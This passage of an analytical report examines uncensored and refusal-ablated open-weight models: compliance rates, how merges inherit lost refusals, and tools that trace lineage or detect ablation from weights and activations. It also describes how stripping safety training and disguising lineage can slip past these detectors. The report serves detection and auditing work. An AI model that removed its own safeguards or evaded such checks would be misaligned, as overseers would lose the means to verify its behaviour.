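$$s \ge \frac{a-1}{4} = \frac{4.24-1}{4} = 81\%$$

So GPT-4o must have rated at least 81% of the answers as more than minimally harmful, though only 69% contained no refusal phrases. This assumes that the average includes refusals, as the ordinary models' low average of 1.94 suggests. For those models, the same formula gives a minimum of 23.5%, which is almost exactly the share of their answers that contained no refusal phrases.

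Models sometimes open an answer with a warning and then comply, which would explain the difference. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which 15% of nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models did this. Two of the models, which had been stripped of their safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

In the same pilot, compliance across all the models rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Because the stated purpose affects compliance this much, percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, even for the same model. This also applies to makers' own figures, such as the 2.2% refusal rate that, according to 10a Labs, Venice.ai reports for the Dolphin model it commissioned.

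### What merges and copies inherit

Lin and colleagues compared each group of uncensored models with its parents, again by counting answers without a refusal phrase.

| How the maker produced the model | Uncensored models | Their parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or ablation | 68% to 78% | 13% to 21% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Merges and compressed copies behaved much like their parents. The small differences could easily be noise, since each row for these models covers only 12 derivatives. If compliance varies between models by 11 to 16 points, as it did in Sokhansanj's test, an average over 12 models has a standard error of 3 to 5 points.

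For copies, this is what one would expect. A copy of an uncensored model is about as uncensored as the original, whatever its uploader calls it. Merges are less predictable, because their parents can differ. Konstanta-7B is a real counterpart to the invented Nightlark-8B, with one parent that refuses much less than the other:

| Model | Answers without a refusal phrase | Average harm score from GPT-4o |
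|---|---|---|
| PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a (parent) | 47 of 55 | 4.69 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 (parent) | 26 of 55 | 3.83 |
| Konstanta-7B (merge) | 32 of 55 | 4.65 |

Lin and colleagues describe the merge as intermediate. This is true by the phrase count, although the merge is closer to the milder parent. By harm score, it is almost the same as the "Evil" parent. It may have inherited the milder parent's habit of giving warnings without many of its actual refusals. The name of one parent gives users some idea what to expect, but the name "Konstanta" does not.

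These results show that a merge can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. A hobbyist who picks an uncensored parent for its prose style may publish a model that answers harmful requests, and never mention refusals on the card. The results don't show how often merges in general lack refusals, because the team drew its 12 merges from models that the classifier had already labelled as uncensored.

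### Labels or lineage

Lin and colleagues' graph, which links models to their parents and training data, is useful because refusal behaviour passes from parent to child. A language model first turns the description and recorded origins of each point in the graph into a list of numbers, $h$. The classifier then computes a new list for each point $v$ from those of its neighbours $u$:

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} W h_u$$

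Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours, $W$ is a table of weights that the classifier learns, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is the attention weight for each neighbour. A final step uses the new list to classify the model as uncensored or not.

The team compared several methods on 2,436 models with known labels, half of them uncensored:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Searching the metadata for keywords | 74.2% |
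| Asking Llama 3.3 to read the metadata | 85.4% |
| Spreading known labels along the links | 87.0% |
| Graph method without datasets | 98.3% |
| Full graph method | 98.9% |

The keyword search made about 630 mistakes, and nearly all of them must have been ordinary models wrongly flagged as uncensored. The published averages for precision and recall fit only if nearly all the mistakes were of one kind, and most of the uncensored models had an "uncensored" tag that the search could find. The search therefore wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary models, probably because companies' model cards use some of the same words to describe what they filtered out. Any census that relies on keywords alone could overcount uncensored models in the same way.

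The test can't measure how many unlabelled models a keyword search misses, because it includes so few of them. Of the 1,218 uncensored models, 866 came from a pool with the "uncensored" tag and the rest from a directory. Since the ordinary models all came from companies and other organisations, a classifier could do well just by learning to tell an organisation's model card from a hobbyist's. Closely related models may also have appeared in both the training and test portions, which would make the task easier still.

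It is also unclear how much of the graph method's success comes from lineage, because the team didn't make the natural comparison with a classifier trained only on the descriptions. Spreading labels along the links got only 87.0% right, so much of the method's accuracy probably comes from the descriptions.

The method identified ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B as uncensored from its parent and training data, and the model later answered 51 of the 55 prompts without a refusal phrase. But the method wrongly classed Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because its card includes a warning about unpredictable output. It also missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, which has no description or recorded relatives, even though the model's name includes the word "uncensored".

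The behavioural test is better evidence for the classifier, since all 84 uncensored labels held up, but its random sample included only 12 compressed copies. Even if 22% of the copies had wrong labels, a random sample of 12 would contain no mistakes about one time in 20:

$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$$

That would be about 1,900 repositories. The real number is probably much lower, because a copy's label should be right whenever its parent's is, but the sample is too small to rule out 1,900.

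### What a label leaves out

You can't tell from a label which requests a model will still refuse. In Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compliance with harmful instructions rose from almost nothing in unmodified models to more than 75% in modified ones. It rose least for prompts asking for biased content. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who modify models care less about removing those refusals.

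A label also doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. Sokhansanj concludes that makers don't need to give up capability to remove refusals, but only measured how often models produced errors or nonsense and didn't test them on ordinary tasks.

One widely downloaded ablated model does score lower than its original. huihui-ai's version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had about 216,000 downloads when an independent tester compared the two. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, it scored 83.8%, compared with 84.4% for the original, a difference that could be noise. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it chose the correct answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the original. On a version of that test with several correct answers per question, it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.3%.

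The TruthfulQA losses are probably real, but the edit may have caused them by making the model more inclined to agree with popular beliefs, rather than by making it forget facts. On its model card, huihui-ai describes the method as a crude proof of concept, so a more careful edit of the same model might do less damage.

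## Can a model's parents be identified from its weights?

A model's parents can usually be identified from its weights if the parents are still available for comparison. In small tests, researchers have used weights to determine whether two models are related, usually which of them came first, and in a few cases the proportions of a merge. A test that shows two models are related may not show which is the parent or which other models went into a merge. Ordinary lineage tests also can't detect that a model was edited to remove its refusals, and a person still has to check the results of the detectors built for this. No hub appears to run any of these tests routinely.

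### Telling whether two models are related

Fine-tuned models stay close to their parents. A standard way to measure how close is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

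Their free tool, also called modelDNA, takes a weight fingerprint, a compact set of measurements of a model's weights. Each model file begins with an index of where its weights are stored, so the tool can download only the parts it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare two fingerprints number by number.

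The fingerprint combines four kinds of signal:

| Signal | What the tool measures | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | How much the weights vary within each layer, from the first layer to the last | The pattern survives long further training |
| Small vectors | Scaling factors and offsets between the large blocks of weights | There are few enough to read in full |
| Weight samples | Cosine similarity at matching positions | It is the cheapest test for ordinary fine-tunes |
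| Spectra | The strength of the main patterns in some of the layers | Reordering a layer's units doesn't change them |

These numbers are hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the spread curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool therefore shows the usual range for unrelated models next to every score.

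modelDNA turns the four signals into a probability that the model descends from a given candidate. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it calls the resemblance suggestive and declines to decide, and it also abstains when two closely related candidates score almost the same. If it can't compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

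They tested the tool on 15 models from the Hub, with eight candidate parents. They took the correct answers from the publishing organisations' documents, because the tool is meant to check the base_model field. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the score, with probabilities of at least 0.94. None of the 107 wrong pairings reached 0.90. The other two models were of kinds the tool was known to handle poorly, one with extra layers and the other a copy in a compressed format that the tool can't fully read.

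This is a good result on a small test. If 1% of comparisons between unrelated models gave a false match, a test with 107 such comparisons would still produce no errors about a third of the time, since $0.99^{107} \approx 0.34$. At that rate, checking a model against all 37 base models in the tool's database would give at least one false match 31% of the time. The highest-scoring pair of unrelated models also reached 0.66, high enough for the tool to report a suggestive resemblance. Bin Adil and Aamir mistakenly write that no pair fell in that range.

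Companies have started to publish similar tools. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, which compares two models' architecture, weights and way of splitting text into units. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) applies the kit to Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built from Qwen weights and others from Llama weights or its own. Public documents record which weights Nvidia used for each model, so the models are a useful test of whether a relationship is still detectable after another company has trained and released the model.

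### Comparing answers instead of weights

Websites that run uncensored models don't normally let visitors inspect the weights, so some tests compare only what two models write. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one such test, published earlier by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, on 176 open-weight models. The test found 146 of 160 true parent-child pairs (91.3%) and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so 99.3% of the links it reported were correct.

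The 99.3% figure depends on the share of tested pairs that were related, which was one in 16. Two models picked at random from a hub are much less likely to be related. If one pair in 1,000 were related, a million comparisons with the same error rates would produce about 913 correct matches and 416 false ones, so only 69% of the matches would be right. The false-match rate is also estimated from a single error, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The test is more useful for checking a short list of suspected parents than for searching a whole hub.

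### Upload dates and family trees

Similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can't show which of two related models is the parent. On a hub, the easiest clue is the upload date. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of the pairs where uploaders had documented the relationship.

They used this to fill in missing parents on their map of the Hub, the Model Atlas. Their method goes through the models in order of upload and links each one to an earlier model with similar weights. It assumes that exact duplicates and quantized copies have no children, because 99.41% of quantized models on the Hub have none on record. It also uses dates to distinguish two easily confused patterns: successive uploaded stages of one training run, where each stage is the parent of the next, and siblings, made by training the same model several times with different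 settings. To save time, the method compares only 100 units from each model.

Horwitz and two other researchers had earlier developed a method called MoTHer, which ignores dates. It places models in a tree by the distance between their weights, and decides which is the parent from how common extreme values are among the weights. The newer method did much better on all three families that the team tested:

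| Family | Correct parents, MoTHer | Correct parents, Model Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 50.5% | 85.1% |

Much of the improvement comes from knowing how people use the Hub. Without the rule about quantized copies, accuracy on the Llama family would have been 36.6%.

Even 80% accuracy is too low for tracing a long lineage. If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is only a 51% chance that all three links from Nightlark-8B-GGUF back to Larch-8B are right. The developer of Stemma, a research prototype that traces lineages and licences, advises users to treat its family trees as ranked guesses for a person to check.

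The Model Atlas method copies the parents of merges from model cards where the merging software has listed them, rather than working them out from the weights. This raises its score in the table by up to four percentage points. MoTHer can't represent merges because it gives every model a single parent.

Dates can also be misleading. If the maker of a parent model deletes it and somebody uploads it again, the parent will appear newer than its children. Dates also don't help when a company finds two unlabelled files on its own servers, or when two developers disagree about which model came first.

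### Using a third model as a witness

Li and colleagues developed a test that finds the order from weights alone. It requires a third model from the same family, which they call the witness.

For each of the two models, the test computes the cosine between the weight changes that lead from it to the other model and to the witness, then picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. The changes from the parent to the child and to the witness usually go in unrelated directions, because their makers trained them on different things. The changes from the child to the parent and to the witness partly coincide, because both involve undoing the child's training.

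Let $\lambda$ be the size of the child's changes divided by the size of the witness's, and $\rho$ the cosine between the two sets of changes. Then

$$\text{overlap at the parent} = \rho \qquad \text{overlap at the child} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

The test gives the right order whenever $\rho < \lambda/2$.

If the child and the witness have changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions ($\lambda = 1$, $\rho = 0$), the overlap is 0 at the parent and $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ at the child, so the test correctly picks the parent. If the child's changes are a tenth the size of the witness's and slightly aligned with them ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.1$), the overlap is 0.1 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the test wrongly picks the child.

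The second case could matter for refusal ablation, because ablation may change the weights only slightly compared with a full fine-tune. This follows from the formula, but Li and colleagues did not test it. None of the models in their list is labelled as ablated.

A small edit alone would not cause the mistake. The median alignment in the data was 0.0006, and 90% of values were below 0.025. With typical alignment, the test would still order the models correctly even if the child's changes were a tenth the size of the witness's.

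| Size of child's changes relative to witness's | Alignment | Overlap at parent | Overlap at child | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Right |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Wrong |
| One tenth | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.099 | Right |
| Equal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Wrong |

The case in the last row may be the more realistic danger for ablated models. Two people who ablate the same parent are trying to suppress the same pattern, so their edits could be strongly aligned. An auditor would do better to use an ordinary fine-tune as the witness, or to average over several witnesses.

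### How reliable the order is

Li and colleagues tested their method on 16 families, each with one base model and between 7 and 14 descendants. It gave the right order in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On the same models, MoTHer's rule for direction was right 74.4% of the time, and a rule that picks the model with the smaller weights was right 76.9% of the time.

The 95.3% accuracy is for 1,542 decisions about only 160 parent-child pairs, because the researchers judged each pair several times with different witnesses. When they averaged over all the witnesses available for a pair, accuracy rose to 99.4%.

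The condition $\rho < \lambda/2$ did not hold in any of the 73 mistakes, and many involved extreme cases. One fine-tune of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, had changed so little that some witnesses' changes were about 100,000 times larger. Three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model were almost identical, with alignments of at least 0.9999. Near-identical fine-tunes are probably common on a hub where people follow the same tutorials and upload the results.

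The researchers took the correct answers from the Hub's metadata and model descriptions, which may contain errors. These labels list OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT as siblings, both trained from Qwen3-8B, but judging by their names, the first was probably trained from the second. The two models had an alignment of 0.9985 and account for two of the 73 mistakes, so part of the measured error may come from incorrect labels.

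The task was also simpler than most real audits, because the two models were already known to be parent and child, and the method only had to identify which was the parent. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with an accuracy of 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally. Nearly all the families had just two generations. Li and colleagues also trained five chains of three successive fine-tunes themselves, and the method put all five in the right order, but this test was small and controlled.

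The study also included its own merges of sibling models, made with TIES and SLERP. With one witness, the test recognised the merge as a descendant of the shared base model about 96% to 97% of the time, but it did not identify the two siblings that were merged.

### Working out the recipe of a merge

When the candidate parents are known, finding the proportions of a merge is a matter of solving the merge formula backwards. Take the three-weight example from the first section, with the same starting model and parents but a new merge whose weights are 1.28, 2.18 and 3.18. The first step is to subtract the starting model from everything:

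| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in parent 1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Change in parent 2 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Change in the merge | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

Only parent 1 changed the first weight, so its share must be $0.28/0.4 = 0.7$. Only parent 2 changed the second, so its share is $0.18/0.6 = 0.3$. The third weight confirms this, since $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

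Real merges don't fit so neatly, because software rounds the weights and methods such as DARE delete some changes at random. Suppose the merge's weights are rounded to 1.3, 2.2 and 3.2. No pair of shares now fits all three exactly, so the least-squares method looks for the shares $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

$$(0.3 - 0.4\alpha_1)^2 + (0.2 - 0.6\alpha_2)^2 + (0.2 - 0.3\alpha_1 + 0.1\alpha_2)^2$$

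The estimated shares are about 0.76 and 0.33, which leaves −0.09 for the starting model because all the shares must add up to 1. These estimates are rough because they use only three weights. modelDNA samples about half a million positions, so most of these errors cancel out.

The method works because it requires the shares to add up to 1. The parents' weights are usually so similar, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, that they can't be told apart by fitting the raw weights. The requirement lets the tool subtract the weights of their common ancestor and compare only the changes, which usually differ greatly from one parent to the next.

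Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on three models whose makers had published how they made them:

| Model | How its maker produced it | What modelDNA recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, in proportions that vary by layer | Proportions that correlate with the published ones at 0.999 in attention layers and 0.970 in the others | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Merge of three models using DARE and TIES, with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
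| AlphaMonarch-7B | Made from Monarch-7B | A share of 1.000 for Monarch-7B and about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

NeuralPipe is the most convincing case. The largest error in the attention layers was 0.048, which rules out a large constant error there; a high correlation alone would not. The proportions in the published recipe also zigzag from layer to layer, a pattern that a wrong method would be unlikely to reproduce by accident.

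The Monarch result is less impressive than it looks. The recovered mixing weights are within 0.011 of the published ones, but guessing a third for each parent would have come within 0.034. Two of the parents had changed in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.987, which makes it hard to separate their shares.

The tool didn't label Monarch a merge. It applies that label only when a mixture of candidate parents removes at least 30% of the difference that the best single candidate leaves unexplained. The mixture removed 78% for NeuralPipe but only 22% for Monarch, where DARE's random deletions had added noise. Lowering the threshold enough to include Monarch would mislabel some ordinary fine-tunes as merges, since they can reach about 25%.

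### When a parent is missing from the list

The tool can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it a list that included AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not its parent, it attributed 44% of the model to one of those ancestors. It correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but the percentages alone would have been misleading.

For uncensored models, this could hide the parent that made them uncensored. Nightlark-8B is half Larch-8B-abliterated and half Larch-8B-Story. Suppose the ablated model has disappeared from the Hub, and somebody runs the fit with only Larch-8B and Larch-8B-Story as candidates. If the ablation edit is a tenth the size of the fiction fine-tune's changes and unrelated to them, the fit will give each candidate about half. This mixture would remove about 90% of the difference left by the best single candidate, well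 over the 30% threshold. The result would look like a harmless merge of the original model and a fiction model. The ablation edit would appear only as a small unexplained remainder, which is easy to mistake for rounding error.

Choosing the candidates is also a problem for ordinary merges. modelDNA's scan flags a possible merge only when a model matches two different families. For the usual merge within one family, the scan names only the family, so the user has to guess the parents. The best place to start is still the list of parents that the merging software puts on the model card. The user can then check that list with the fit.

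These tools cannot yet identify the parents of frankenmerges, which stack layers from different models. modelDNA does not try to decompose them. It also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, although it reported that the layer counts differed.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so a weight test can't identify the teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from the previous section's test of refusals, has weights that descend from Qwen but was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. A weight test could identify only Qwen as a parent.

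### Detecting the removal of refusals

modelDNA has eight possible verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage, likely merge, unresolved family resemblance, no match and insufficient evidence. None of them is for refusal ablation. An ablated model would probably come out as a fine-tune, or even as a copy if the edit was small enough. This happened with one lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 model, which the tool classed as a quantized copy because its weight samples had a cosine of 0.9998 with the original's. A fingerprint can therefore identify an ablated model's parent without giving any hint that its refusals are gone.

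*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) introduced a scanner that examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. The scanner runs matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measures the gap between the two groups' activations. Developers' safety training usually widens this gap, so a small one may mean that the safety training has been altered.

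The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly. It gave an ablated Llama model a warning, with a gap of 3.33 where the pass mark was 3.5, but it passed an ablated Gemma model with a gap of 4.54. Messenger reports that comparing the Gemma model with a clean original reveals the edit. The published thresholds might not catch it, since the model's similarity to the original was 0.84 and the scanner requires only 0.8. The model could still fail the scanner's other check, on how much the gap has changed. Neither version of the test could detect a third model, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama that had a normal gap of 5.45 and complied with 97% of harmful requests.

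The scanner also flagged Mistral AI's own Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which nobody had modified. The warning was partly justified, because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. But the result shows that scanning a model by itself can't distinguish one that has lost its refusals from one that rarely refused to begin with.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, gets around this by always comparing a model with its original. The test combines two measures. One is how much the gap between harmful and harmless requests has shrunk since the original. The other is how concentrated the weight changes are. Any table of changes can be broken down into separate patterns with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, and the test calculates the share that belongs to the strongest:

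$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}$$

With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, for example, the share is $9/11$, or 82%. Ablation tends to produce a high share because it is a narrow edit, but some harmless changes and extra training that makes a model refuse more also tend to produce one. The gap between the two kinds of request, rather than the share, indicates that refusals have gone down.

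The two measures work better together. Models made with Heretic, the automated ablation program, sometimes kept a fairly normal gap, but the weight measure detected them. Hurtado tested the combination on 57 ablated or otherwise uncensored models and 37 ordinary derivatives. The combination missed four of the 57 and wrongly flagged five of the 37, including two of the nine ordinary merges. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied it to others, the test detected 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary ones. On the same models, Messenger's two tests detected 35% and 42%.

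These error rates would still be a problem on a hub, where most models are ordinary. If 1.5% of the Hub's language models are uncensored, as estimated earlier, and the test performs equally well there, it would flag about 12% of all language models, and only about one flag in nine would be correct. Hurtado presents the test as a way to choose which models a person should look at, which is a reasonable use for it.

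The test's real performance may be lower. Hurtado left out 14 models that still refused harmful requests, and those models were probably among the hardest to classify. None of the 57 uncensored models was a merge, so nobody knows how well the test would detect the halved edit in a merge like Nightlark.

### Hidden parents and false claims

Identifying a model's parents is harder when someone is trying to deceive the tester. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of deception. Someone may build on another developer's model and alter the result to conceal its origin, or may falsely claim that a successful model descends from their own.

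Researchers have shown that deliberate changes to a model can defeat fingerprints that others had considered robust. Using several signals makes this harder, since a change that defeats one may not defeat the rest, and a model that matches on only some of them is suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool can withstand a determined opponent. Hurtado also found that somebody with full control of a model can train it to pass the ablation test.

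The ablation test also depends on having the genuine original model. A platform that accepted whatever parent the uploader named could compare the model with the wrong one, so Hurtado recommends getting the original from its publisher in a verifiable form.

Shang and colleagues propose that a trusted authority settle disputes. The parent's owner would submit the model and supporting evidence, such as its weights before training. Their method then checks whether what the child learned and forgot is consistent with how its weights changed. A large company could probably supply such evidence, but the maker of a merge three generations down usually couldn't. The Hub also has no such authority.

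Fingerprints are better suited to the many models whose uploaders simply left the parent out, because nobody has tried to hide anything.

### Whether hubs run these tests

No hub appears to routinely check a model's lineage from its weights. Shang and colleagues write that platforms often lack effective ways to verify lineage. Users run Cisco's toolkit and modelDNA themselves. modelDNA also has a public scanner on Hugging Face, where anyone can enter a model's name, but its published family tree covers only 55 models.

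Hugging Face's own features seem to rely on what uploaders declare. On 28 May, Hugging Face (2026) announced a filter to hide every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy, leaving only original base models. If the filter uses the declared relation types, it will still show derivatives whose uploaders named no parent.

The computing required doesn't explain the absence. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting 100,000 uploads a month would take about five machines running continuously. Covering the 2.9 million models already on the Hub would take 100 machines around 40 days. The actual job would be smaller, since modelDNA handles only language models and can't read every file format.

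False matches are a better reason for caution. An error rate of only 0.1% per upload would produce about 100 wrong results a month, and each could look like an accusation that someone had hidden a model's origin. Hugging Face could avoid most of this problem by sending the uploader a suggested parent to accept or reject, as its automated accounts already do with entries they find in model cards.
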